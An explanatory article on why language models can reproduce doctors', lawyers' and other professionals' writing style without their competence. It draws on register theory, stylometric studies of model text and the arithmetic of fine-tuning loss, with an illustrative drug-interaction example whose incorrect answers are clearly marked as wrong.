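# When language models imitate professional register without the underlying competence

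## What register and competence are, and how models learn from expert text

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns from an enormous quantity of existing writing, some of it by doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists, so it can produce a discharge letter or a contract clause that looks as if a professional wrote it. When a person writes such prose, it is rough evidence that they know the job, because most people learn a profession's language while learning to practise it. A model learns the language by predicting text. It may also have learned to do the work, or part of it, or very little of it, and readers cannot tell which from the prose alone.

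### Register

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language tied to a social situation or role. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with dialect, which is defined by the background of its speakers. People of any background can write in a register because it is defined by context. A surgeon from Glasgow and a surgeon from Houston have different dialects but write operation notes in much the same register. Registers also contain smaller registers. Medical writing, for example, includes case notes, which include anaesthetists' notes.

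A professional register is the vocabulary, grammar, tone and layout by which people recognise a member of a profession. Theories differ on how a register forms, but part of the explanation is that any group comes to favour words for the things that matter to it, as Grieve and colleagues point out. Doctors say "rhabdomyolysis" because they need a short name for the breakdown of muscle fibres, which can damage the kidneys. So the register carries some content, and using the word correctly takes a little knowledge, though much less than treating the patient does.

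### Competence, judgment and tacit knowledge

Competence is the ability to do a profession's work correctly. It is judged by the outcome or by an expert who checks the work, not by how the answer sounds. Professional bodies require more than factual knowledge. *Good medical practice*, the General Medical Council's standard for doctors in the UK, requires them to recognise the limits of their competence, prescribe only with adequate knowledge of the patient's health, and consult colleagues or refer the patient elsewhere when necessary. It also requires a sufficient command of English, as one duty among many.

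North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence* (2016) requires lawyers to have the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the client's matter reasonably needs. According to the rule's comment, perhaps the most fundamental legal skill is "determining what kind of legal problems a situation may involve". A newly admitted lawyer can be as competent as one with long experience, according to the same comment, and a lawyer can become adequate in a wholly unfamiliar field through study.

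Judgment is the part of competence that involves recognising what kind of problem one is facing, deciding what matters in a case and what to do when no rule applies, and knowing when to refuse, refer or admit ignorance. *Clinical judgement and the medical profession* (Kienle and Kiene, 2011) defends it as central to a doctor's work, but also describes critics in medicine who see it as an irrational black box or a cover for not having kept up with the journals. That dispute is one reason to test judgment by its results, like the rest of competence.

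Judgment is hard to write down, and the usual explanation is that it depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a skilled person uses but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known wording of it, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (1962) had already said that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", using the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride well. Recognising a face is similar. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

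Polanyi offered an explanation of why skilled people cannot fully describe what they do. A skilled person attends to a whole, such as the road ahead or the disease in a patient, by relying on many small particulars, such as muscle movements or clues in the patient's appearance. The person knows these particulars only through what they contribute to the whole. Attending to the particulars themselves spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. People do teach skills, but Polanyi argued that instructions always leave a gap, and that a pupil who bridges it has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. For example, medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside.

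Writers on medical training have stressed the importance of tacit knowledge. Kienle and Kiene hold that it separates the master from the apprentice, and that experts who try to spell out their own rules easily slip back to the level of a novice. Papadimos, Hsu and Pappada (2026) go further in *Insights From Michael Polanyi*, arguing that a learner who is not physically beside the teacher is highly likely to fail at the task. Their paper is an editorial and does not measure how often such learners fail.

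Their view suggests, but does not establish, that a program that learns from text starts at a serious disadvantage because text holds only what experts managed to tell. Polanyi's claim concerns what people can state as explicit rules. His medical students acquired their skill from cases and practice, and a language model also learns from instances without anyone stating the rules to it. His argument leaves open whether written instances are enough.

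### One question, four answers

An invented case shows that register and competence can occur separately. A patient takes simvastatin, one of a family of cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins. A doctor has prescribed the antibiotic clarithromycin for a chest infection, and the patient asks whether it is safe to take both. Here are four possible replies.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert manner | "Contraindicated. Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, the isoenzyme that metabolises simvastatin, and the raised plasma levels carry a risk of myopathy and rhabdomyolysis. If clarithromycin is essential, withhold simvastatin for the duration of the course." | "No clinically significant interaction. Simvastatin undergoes limited hepatic metabolism, so CYP3A4 inhibition by clarithromycin has little effect on plasma levels. Continue simvastatin at the usual dose and monitor for symptoms of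 myopathy." |
| Plain manner | "No, don't take them together. The antibiotic makes simvastatin build up in your blood, and that can seriously damage your muscles. Ask your doctor or pharmacist about stopping the simvastatin until you finish the antibiotic." | "Yes, that's fine. One is for your cholesterol and the other is for the infection, so they do different jobs and won't get in each other's way. Just take both as normal." |

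The facts in the "right" column are based on the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins*, a British guide for health professionals. The plain replies imitate the style of the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines*, which warns patients about the same pair of drugs in everyday words. The same health service writes in both registers, so plain language does not show that a writer lacks expertise.

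A patient with no medical training can see that the correct expert reply contains technical terms, a mechanism and a firm instruction. They cannot tell whether the enzyme breaks down simvastatin, which is the fact the advice depends on. The incorrect expert reply has the same three features, plus sensible-sounding advice about monitoring. A patient who received both replies would notice that they contradict each other, but a patient who asks once receives only one.

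The plain replies show more of their reasoning. A reader can follow the correct one and act on it, but can't tell from it whether the writer knew the answer or guessed. The incorrect one relies on the argument that drugs with different purposes don't interfere with each other. A careful reader might find that argument weak, but would still need to know something about drugs, or ask a pharmacist, to reject it with any confidence.

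Changing one word in the incorrect expert reply, from simvastatin to rosuvastatin, another statin, would also bring it close to the advice of the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service. The body metabolises only a little rosuvastatin, and patients can continue it with clarithromycin. This is a typical error in professional register. The vocabulary is right and the reasoning is of a kind that pharmacists use, but the advice applies to a different medicine.

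Even the correct replies show only limited competence, because they answer the question as the patient asked it. A pharmacist might first ask what else the patient takes, or whether another antibiotic would work. For a third statin, atorvastatin, British guidance is to avoid the combination if possible. If it can't be avoided, the prescriber should consider why the patient needs the statin before pausing it, or cap its dose at 20 mg a day.

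Competent authorities can also disagree. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service usually advises patients to restart a statin as soon as the antibiotic course ends, partly because that is easier to remember. Ireland's national health service, the HSE, advises in its *Macrolides drug interactions table* that simvastatin stay suspended for seven days after the course ends. An expert marking a reply on that point has to accept a range of answers, and a decision to refer the patient would be even harder to mark.

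### Where a model meets expert language

Models first learn from expert text in pre-training, when the developer assembles a very large collection of text and trains the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources for the company's training material as a whole: public information on the internet, material from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a base model asked for the capital of France may respond with more quiz questions about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

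At this stage the model is trained to predict text from pharmacists' guidance, patient leaflets and strangers' guesses on forums alike. Grieve and colleagues argue that any language model is a model of the varieties of language its training collection represents, even if nobody has specified them. Nearly every line on a page of drug guidance is in the professional register, while the fact that simvastatin is the dangerous one may take up a line or two. Developers who want a specialist model can continue the same training on a narrower collection, such as clinical notes. The model then predicts that kind of text more accurately, since a narrow variety of language varies less than a broad one.

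The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Training raises the probability of each token that the example's author wrote. That author may be a professional or a more capable model. A model trained this way on another model's outputs is called an imitation model. In Verma's summary, this stage teaches form. An example answer shows its author's final choices, but it includes the alternatives the author considered and rejected only if someone wrote them down.

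In preference training, people compare pairs of the model's own answers and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred answers. Often a second, smaller model learns to predict these choices and stands in for the people. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Verma points out that a judge of this kind is open to flattery and padding. Much depends on who compares the answers. A pharmacist who saw the two expert-manner replies about simvastatin would pick the safe one, but a rater without that training would have little to go on except the manner, which is the same in both.

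Many developers add a further stage in which a program checks the result, for instance whether a mathematical answer is correct or software passes its tests. Flattery doesn't affect such a check, though Verma warns that the check can still measure the wrong thing. The method also requires something a program can verify. A program could check the answer to the simvastatin question against a table of drug interactions, but there is no such table for deciding whether to send a patient to a specialist.

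Someone using a finished model can give it a role prompt, an instruction that casts the model as a person, for example "You are an experienced clinical pharmacist". The prompt teaches the model nothing, because it changes only the text that the model has to continue and not its stored parameters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests why this has any effect. It proposes that models learn to simulate many different characters in pre-training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, as Anthropic's *Persona selection model* explains for general readers, a user is in effect talking to a character in a story that the model generates. A role prompt replaces the default character, as Kauvar's *Circuit Vignette* puts it, with another that the model learned in pre-training. The new character presumably has a pharmacist's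 manner, but it is less clear that it has a pharmacist's knowledge.

### Four explanations and where they part

Developers have had their own view of which stage does what. OpenAI, describing GPT-4, credited pre-training with the ability to predict, reason and solve problems, and post-training (everything that comes after) with making the model safer and more usable. Researchers who try to explain the gap between manner and competence divide along related lines, and four views stand out:

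- Imitation passes on style alone, so a model that copies expert answers acquires their wording and layout while its ability to get things right stays roughly where it was.
- Training brings out competence already present, because the model took in its knowledge during pre-training and later examples mainly select the form in which it appears.
- Experts' words carry judgment, and a model that learns from enough of them, especially where experts set out their reasoning, can learn to decide as they do.
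- Rewards for approval widen the gap, since people who cannot check an answer reward the one that sounds right.

Some of these views are compatible. Someone could hold that pre-training supplies the competence and that approval then rewards the wrong use of it. But the views differ on three questions of fact.

One question is whether giving a model an expert role changes how often it is correct. If the role supplies only style, telling a model that it is a pharmacist should move its replies from the bottom row of the table to the top without changing whether they are correct. If the model already has the competence and the role cues it, more of the replies should also become correct.

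Another question is whether listeners can tell the correct pharmacist from the incorrect one. The case against rewarding models for approval assumes that listeners often cannot. If raters could reliably spot the incorrect pharmacist, they would reward the correct one, and preference training would then narrow the gap between register and competence.

Whether the gap between register and competence persists in current models is still an open question. If expert writing conveys judgment as well as register, the gap should shrink as models learn from more and better examples of it. But if the gap comes from training that rewards raters' approval, some of it should survive even in very capable models, mostly on the questions raters find hardest to check.

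## What makes a professional register recognisable, and how closely models match it

Linguists explain the distinctive style of professional writing in two ways. On the functional account, doctors write as they do because the work requires it. On the indexical account, certain words and habits have come to signal "doctor", and people can pick up those signals without learning any medicine. The indexical account can therefore explain a writer with perfect register and no competence, which would be hard to explain by function alone.

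### Register as a product of the work

The best-known functional account of register comes from the linguist Michael Halliday. Susanna Shore traces its history in a chapter of *Registers of Communication* (Agha and Frog, 2015). The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski held that a word's meaning is its function in the situation where people use it, and Halliday's teacher, J. R. Firth, brought that idea into linguistics. Halliday treated a language as a stock of possible meanings, and a register as the part of that stock that people draw on in a particular type of situation.

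Halliday described situations by their field (the activity or subject), tenor (the relationship between the people involved) and mode (the part language plays, including whether it is spoken or written). In a hospital case note, the field is the patient's illness and treatment, which calls for exact names of drugs and symptoms. The tenor is one clinician informing another, so the writer need not explain terms or be friendly. The mode is a written record that a busy colleague may consult, which favours abbreviations and short fragments.

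On Halliday's account, the features of a professional register are there for reasons. A writer who understands those reasons should therefore get the register right even in an unusual case, and someone who only copies it should eventually slip. This is an inference from his theory, which he did not develop to explain impostors, but it would justify readers in treating good professional prose as evidence of ability. Its weak point is that a need can shape how a whole profession writes without every writer understanding it. For example, a medical student can learn to put allergies at the top of a note long before learning which allergies matter.

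### Register as a sign of a kind of person

The indexical account begins with how listeners perceive speech. *The social life of cultural value* (Agha, 2003) examines Received Pronunciation (RP), the prestige accent of British English. In the seventeenth century, English had no widely recognised standard of pronunciation. By the end of the nineteenth, people saw RP as a requirement for the upper ranks of government and the military. Agha calls this process, in which a set of forms becomes a socially recognised register, enregisterment. Much of it happens through talk about speech, which teaches the public to associate particular sounds with particular sorts of people. Newspapers comment on politicians' accents, novelists introduce characters by how they sound, and humorists misspell words to suggest an aristocratic drawl.

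Nearly everyone in Britain recognises Received Pronunciation (RP) from broadcasting, but by some estimates no more than 3% of the population speak it fully. People can learn to recognise the accent through exposure alone, even if their mental image of it is inaccurate, but speaking it takes detailed control. RP has a long vowel in "pass" and "grass" but a short one in "gas" and "lass". If a learner uses the long vowel in too many words, only listeners who know which words take it will notice the mistake.

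How much a listener can tell about a speaker also depends on the listener's experience. Agha quotes the phonetician John Wells on a working-class Liverpool accent, which sounds British to someone from Chicago, northern to someone from the south of England, and working-class to someone from Liverpool, all of whom are right. By analogy, a patient reading a case note may be able to tell only that a doctor wrote it, while a consultant can tell that the writer is a junior doctor from another specialty.

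An accent is an easy case for this account, because nobody needs to know any facts to speak RP. Professional registers carry some content, so they should be harder to separate from competence. *Registers in Circulation* (Gal, 2018) uses the term "grafting" for attaching the register of an authoritative field to a different activity and denying that the two differ. An example closer to professional work is the Institute for Creation Research, which fundamentalist Christians founded in 1972 to defend the biblical account of creation. The institute employed researchers with standard PhDs, published research reports, and built a museum of fossils and labelled samples. Many believers accepted the result as science, though educated secular visitors doubtless found it laughable.

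Gal does not treat all grafting as fakery. In the seventeenth century, John Locke and Robert Boyle borrowed the language of legal testimony to win acceptance for experiments, when the law had far more authority than experimental science. A borrowed register is therefore poor evidence of either competence or incompetence.

On the indexical account, someone can recognise a register without being able to use it, and use it without being able to do the work. The second case resembles what sociologists call interactional expertise, which is fluency in a specialist community's language without the ability to practise. The account also explains why a role prompt is a natural way to ask for a register, since naming a type of person evokes how that person talks. It also suggests that an imitator who works from a profession's public image might overdo its best-known features.

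A single word can fit both accounts. "Rhabdomyolysis" is a useful short name among doctors, and a patient who hears it can also tell that a doctor is speaking. The accounts differ only on whether the word's role as a signal depends on its usefulness.

### How to measure a register

Most researchers who measure how well a model imitates a register use multidimensional analysis, a method the American linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. Following the functional tradition in linguistics, Biber assumed that linguistic features that regularly occur together do so because they serve a common purpose.

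The method starts with a varied collection of texts, which in Biber's case covered 23 registers. A program counts 67 features in each text, such as past-tense verbs, second-person pronouns and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "justification"), and turns most of the counts into rates per thousand words. Some features are much more common than others, so the analyst puts them on the same scale by subtracting the average rate for the whole collection and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate typically varies. For example, if nominalisations average 20 per thousand words with a standard deviation of 10, a text with 40 scores (40 − 20) / 10 = +2 on that feature.

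Next, a statistical technique called factor analysis finds groups of features that rise and fall together across the texts. Biber found six groups and read the texts to work out what each was used for. Most of these groups, called "dimensions", have two opposed sets of features, and texts that use one set often tend to use the other less. A text's score on a dimension is the sum of its standardised rates for the features in one set, minus the sum for those in the other.

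| Dimension | One end | Other end | Some features that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Contractions, "you" and verbs like "think", against nouns, long words and adjectives before nouns |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past-tense verbs, "he" and "she" |
| 3 | Dependent on the situation | Explicit | "Here" and "yesterday", against nominalisations and relative clauses |
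| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral | "Must", "should", "if" clauses |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives that name no agent, "therefore" |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Integrated | "That" clauses after verbs like "say" |

Here is an invented hospital note about a patient who took the two drugs from the earlier example together:

> 72F. Presented with 3-day history of generalised muscle pain and dark urine. Takes simvastatin 40 mg. Clarithromycin started 5 days ago for chest infection. Marked proximal weakness on examination. CK 18,400. Impression: rhabdomyolysis, probably due to drug interaction. Both drugs stopped. IV fluids commenced. Renal function to be repeated in 6 hours.

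"72F" means a 72-year-old woman, and CK is creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle. Tagging some of Biber's features gives the following.

| Feature | In the note | Moves the score towards |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives before nouns | generalised, dark, marked, proximal, renal | Informational |
| First- and second-person pronouns, contractions | none | Informational |
| Nominalisations | infection, weakness, examination, interaction, function | Explicit |
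| Passives that name no agent | was started, were stopped, be repeated | Abstract |
| Past-tense verbs | presented, was, were | Narrative |

The tags are cruder than a reader's judgement. A program that goes by word endings wrongly counts "function" as a nominalisation, and one that looks for a form of "be" misses the passive in "IV fluids commenced". The 67 features also leave out the abbreviations and the missing subjects and articles, which a doctor would probably notice first. The note is also far too short to score, because researchers who use the method on models want at least about 400 words of each text.

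Changing "stopped" to "continued" would keep a woman with severe muscle damage on the two drugs that caused it, but the table of tags would stay essentially the same. Because multidimensional analysis measures only register, it can show how well a model has learned the professional style, regardless of whether the medical content is correct.

### Continuing a human text

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2025) compared models' continuations of human texts with what the person actually wrote next. The researchers started with 12,000 texts from academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts. They gave six models about 500 words of each and asked for 500 more in the same style. After they removed failed responses, 8,290 texts remained. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o Mini, and Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes. The researchers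 tested each size of Llama as a base model and as an instruction-tuned model, meaning one with the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at two to five times the human rate, and nominalisations at one and a half to two times. The Llama base models were much closer to human rates. Vocabulary followed the same pattern. The two GPT-4o models used words such as "tapestry" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as people did.

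A stereotype of educated prose would explain only some of this. GPT-4o used the passive with no agent, one of the best-known marks of scientific writing, only about half as often as people did. The tuned models seem to have acquired their own dense, noun-heavy style, which only partly overlaps with professional prose.

The differences were large enough for a program to detect. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on Biber's features to identify which of seven sources (six models and human writers) had produced a text. It was right 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing, and most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. It misclassified only 4.2% of the model texts as human. Training on thousands of labelled examples gives a program a great advantage over a person reading one letter, so these results are little guide to whether a patient would notice anything.

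Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar design with 16 models and a balanced collection of modern British English. People's style also shifts within a text, and the second part tends to be a little less involved than the first. To account for this, they divided each model's average shift on a dimension by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts. A model that drifts no more than a human author gets a low score.

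Most models shifted towards informational, explicit and non-abstract writing. The shift away from abstract writing is consistent with GPT-4o's shortage of passives, which are among the main features of abstract writing. The models differed little from human writers in how narrative their texts were. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing by this measure, with an overall shift about as large as the difference between two parts of the same human text.

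Most of the models shifted strongly away from words that depend on the speaker's situation, such as "here" and "yesterday". But davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, did very well on that dimension, although it has no surroundings either. Later training is therefore a likelier cause of the shift than the lack of a situation.

The most useful comparison for professional writing is between two versions of GPT-3.5, one that continues text and one tuned for chat. The first also had some preference training, so it is not a pure base model. On the first two dimensions, the chat version's fiction differed greatly from the other version's, but its press and academic writing differed little. Much of the damage that assistant training does to style is therefore in novels and memoirs. When GPT-4.5 continued a memoir passage about hope, it wrote a run of adjectives, "brave, grounding, life-giving",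 where the author kept reasoning in plain sentences.

These findings are for English. When Milička and colleagues repeated the test in Czech, the shifts were much larger and several models could not produce usable text. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, scored about as badly as the worst models in English. A Czech doctor might therefore find a model's case notes odd in ways that an English doctor would never see.

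### Writing from a description

Writing a referral letter on request is harder than continuing a text, because the model usually gets only the facts and the purpose, not 500 words in the right register. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of task in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* They described the situation to seven openly available instruction-tuned models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and asked for conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, stories and news reports. For research papers, the description was the abstract of a real paper.

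The researchers compared 600 model-written texts per register with 600 human ones. They treated each text as a point in a space with one axis for each of 67 features, so each set of texts forms a cloud. They measured the distance between two clouds using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A model with the right averages but too little variety would therefore still score badly. To know what counts as close, they also measured the distance between random samples of human texts.

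In all five registers, every model's texts differed more from the human texts than human samples differed from each other. Showing the models up to three human examples usually helped only a little. All of them had difficulty with conversation, where their dialogue was less "involved" than people's, meaning that it sounded more like written prose. In research introductions, every model except the fully open Apertus 70B tended to use a more narrative style than human writers.

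Much of this shift towards narrative may come from present participial clauses, which count towards Biber's narrative dimension along with past-tense verbs. All seven models overused these clauses in research writing. In nearly all cases they used fewer past-tense verbs than people did, so they were probably not telling stories about their experiments.

In four of the five registers, the models' texts also tended to vary less than people's. For research introductions, however, Apertus 70B and the small Llama 8B fell within the human range. Nieth and colleagues used only human texts from before the release of ChatGPT, because later texts may be partly machine-written. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that variation in the complexity of online writing fell sharply around ChatGPT's launch. If professionals draft with models too, professional register could move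 closer to the models' version.

### How good the imitation is

None of these studies measured case notes, contracts or engineers' reports. The closest genres they cover are academic writing and news, where the evidence is mixed. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, found systematic grammatical differences between real *New York Times* articles and six models' versions. The differences look smaller in scientific writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used linguistic features to separate human texts from ones that models had produced or altered, and reached an AUC of 0.65. This means that, given one text of each kind, the method would rank them correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

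Human texts in that study contained more dates, partly because models generated fewer references and often removed them when asked to improve a human draft. This difference goes beyond style, because references let readers check claims. It gives some support to the functional account, since the models kept the complex sentences of the scientific register but dropped references those sentences were meant to convey.

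Assistants also tend to write formally without being asked. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays written by people with essays written by models, and found that the models' essays had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when told to edit as little as possible, models cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. So a person with no professional training who asks a model to tidy up a letter is likely to get back a more official-sounding one.

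The imitation is close but imperfect. In English, a base model's text can resemble a human text about as closely as one part of that human text resembles another. Assistants, which most people use, have a measurably different style from human writers, but the difference shows mainly in averages over hundreds of texts and seems smaller in formal prose than in fiction or conversation. These measurements mostly cover models from 2023 to 2025. Newer and larger models did not reliably score higher, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better or worse.

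In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, the larger version of each model did better on tests of ability than the smaller one but had much the same stylistic habits. Instruction tuning made models more useful but made their style less human. If register depended closely on competence, the two should have improved together. In these models they did not, as one would expect from the indexical account of register.

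A model's stylistic habits are also a poor warning sign of errors, because they appear in correct and incorrect answers alike. A doctor who noticed too many participles in a discharge letter would still have to check the drugs. Reinhart and colleagues expect that writers who know a genre will notice and correct text that doesn't fit it, while learners may not notice the problem.

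## The view that imitation passes on style without judgment

The style-only view holds that a model trained to copy experts' answers gains their manner and little else. This view rests on two facts about learning by imitation and does not depend on models being unintelligent. First, the score used in training counts every word equally, although only a few words express the decision. Second, experts base their decisions partly on things they do not write down.

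### The arithmetic of the loss

Supervised fine-tuning works by lowering a number called the loss. For each token of the expert's answer, a program takes the probability that the model gave to that token, based on the question and the expert's earlier tokens, and computes the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these values. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, give the standard formula, which in simplified symbols is:

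> L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the expert's token at position t, and N is the number of tokens. The formula doesn't weight tokens by how much they matter. A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 100%, 0.69 if the probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%.

In a hypothetical 100-token answer from a pharmacist, 96 tokens are conventional, such as grammar, punctuation and stock phrases, and four state the decision, such as which drug to stop. If the loss starts at 1.0 on each conventional token and 2.0 on each decisive one, the model initially gives them probabilities of about 37% and 14%.

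| | Loss on each of 96 conventional tokens | Loss on each of 4 decisive tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| After learning only the manner | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.272 |
| After learning only the decisions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.968 |

Learning the manner cuts a model's average loss by 74% but leaves its advice as unreliable as before, while learning the decisions cuts the loss by only 7%. A developer who chose between the two models by average loss would therefore choose the one with less reliable advice.

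The example explains why a model learns manner first and why a low loss is poor evidence of competence, but it doesn't show that judgment never follows. Once the model has learned the conventional tokens, their loss can't fall much further. The decisive tokens account for about 8% of the total loss at the start and 29% after the model has learned the manner, so further training should focus more on them, provided the model has some way to predict them.

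Researchers disagree about how much the imbalance matters in practice. In *Not All Tokens Matter Equally*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that easy, frequent words dominate the training signal in medical reports. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examined long written-out reasoning and found that a minority of hard-to-predict tokens supplies most of the signal. But it also found what it calls a dilution effect. Routine tokens, such as those in "3 + 2 = 5", lowered the average loss, while tokens that mark key steps in the reasoning still had a loss of about 1.5 after training on one model's solutions, equivalent to a probability of roughly one in five.

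Two papers use different methods to tell which tokens are conventional. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) trains a model on data shuffled so that answers no longer match their questions. The model gets better at predicting boilerplate, which fits any question, but not at predicting content specific to one question. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead swaps a single token and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The tokens that affect the answer need not be technical terms. In the paper's example, replacing "calculate" with "determine" leaves the answer correct, but replacing "consider" with "break" leads to a wrong one.

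### Measuring the imbalance in law and medicine

Heimann and Jacob measured the imbalance in legal text. Each of their training examples answers a yes-or-no question about housing law in a particular place and includes a citation and some standard prose. The citations accounted for 81% of the loss and the answers for 5%. They used 1,176 facts for which Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open base model, had no confident answer, and then fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way.

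The model learned the citations almost perfectly, picking the right one out of ten 99% of the time, up from 58%. It improved much less on the answers. Its AUC for separating places where the answer was yes from those where it was no rose only from 0.56 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. When Heimann and Jacob gave the answers, the citations and the prose equal shares of the loss, the AUC rose to 0.76 and the citations stayed at 98%. Training on the answers alone produced about the same AUC, but citation recall fell to 38%.

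A correct citation has value beyond style because a reader can use it to check the answer. Still, a model that cites the right statute and then misstates the law is close to what critics of imitation have in mind. The remedy counts against the strongest form of their view, since part of the gap came from how the developer divided the loss, and dividing it differently closed some of the gap while still relying on imitation.

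Chest X-ray reports show a similar imbalance. Most of a report is phrases such as "the lungs are clear", and a few words such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) give the diagnosis. Wu and colleagues trained small additions to LLaVA-Med, a medical model that takes images and text, and scored its reports on several measures, including overlap with the wording of the radiologist's report and CheXbert F1, which measures agreement on which of 14 findings are present.

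| CheXpert Plus reports | Overlap in wording | Agreement on findings |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0 | 24.6 |
| Training without extra weight on findings | 18.5 | 23.3 |
| Extra weight on words for findings | 18.4 | 33.5 |

Ordinary training made the model's reports read more like a radiologist's without improving agreement on the findings. Putting extra weight on the diagnostic words then improved that agreement, while the wording stayed about as similar as before. But ordinary training had already raised a third score, which compares the clinical terms in the model's and radiologist's reports and the relations between those terms, from 4.8 to 15.4, so the model had learned some content as well. In a second collection of X-rays, ordinary training lowered agreement on the findings from 34.2 to 28.8, and the extra weight only brought it back to 33.7. All of these scores are automatic,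 and no radiologist judged the reports.

Judgment is harder to grade than yes-or-no facts or named diseases. In Verma's account of training a search agent, the experts in the examples searched, found the results thin, and searched again with a better query before answering. The fine-tuned model wrote equally tidy queries, but when given a real question, it searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma concludes that it had learned what searching looks like but not when a second search is worthwhile, and argues that no set of examples could cover every case. This is a practitioner's anecdote with no measured failure rate, but it is consistent with the fact that the choice between searching again and answering takes up very few tokens in a long example.

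### Hidden information

Putting extra weight on the decisive words helps only if the model could have worked them out from its input. Wu and colleagues gave their model the X-ray, but much expert writing reaches a model without whatever the expert was looking at.

Imagine a doctor who examines X-rays of injured wrists and is always right. The doctor says "fracture" in 70% of cases and "sprain" in 30%, always firmly. A model learns only from the doctor's words, which don't distinguish one patient from another. Its best prediction of the next word gives "fracture" a probability of 70% and "sprain" 30%. If it writes its own diagnoses with those probabilities, the results are as follows.

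| | Model writes "fracture" | Model writes "sprain" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has a fracture | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% |
| Patient has a sprain | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |

The model is right in 49% + 9% = 58% of cases and sounds certain in all of them. It tells about one patient in five that a broken wrist is sprained. A system that always chose the more likely word would be right 70% of the time and sound just as certain, but it would never diagnose a sprain.

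More notes from the same doctor would not help, because the loss on the diagnosis cannot fall below 0.61, the average of −log p for a 70–30 split. Reweighting the tokens doesn't change that minimum. A sensible person in the model's position would say "I haven't seen the X-ray". The training examples never include that sentence, because the doctor had no reason to write it, and they are all written in a firm tone.

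Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) describes a general problem with behaviour cloning, which means training a program to copy an expert's actions. When the expert has information that the model lacks, copying amounts to guessing that information and then acting as confidently as if it were known. The expert rarely needs to ask questions, so the model learns to ask few as well. Gao worries most that if a developer forgets to supply a relevant fact, nothing in the output will reveal the omission.

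The problem can arise even when nothing is hidden. Gao gives the example of a program that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it copies and so doesn't use a calculator often enough. Similarly, a pharmacist who knows a dose by heart doesn't look it up, and a model trained on that pharmacist's answers may not look it up either. Conversely, a model that knows more than the expert will ask needless questions and then give an answer as poor as the expert's.

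Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, identified a further effect they call self-delusion. In their simplest case, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but not told where the prize is, opens each box half the time. In the recordings, however, the box the expert opened always held the prize. So once the model has opened box 1, it takes its own guess as evidence and predicts with certainty that the prize is there.

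If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box opened, the model uses P(θ | a), which is 1 for the box it chose. This is correct when the expert chooses, but when the model chooses, it should use P(θ | do(a)), where "do" marks an action taken without knowledge of θ. This probability is still ½, because a random choice of box gives no information about where the prize is.

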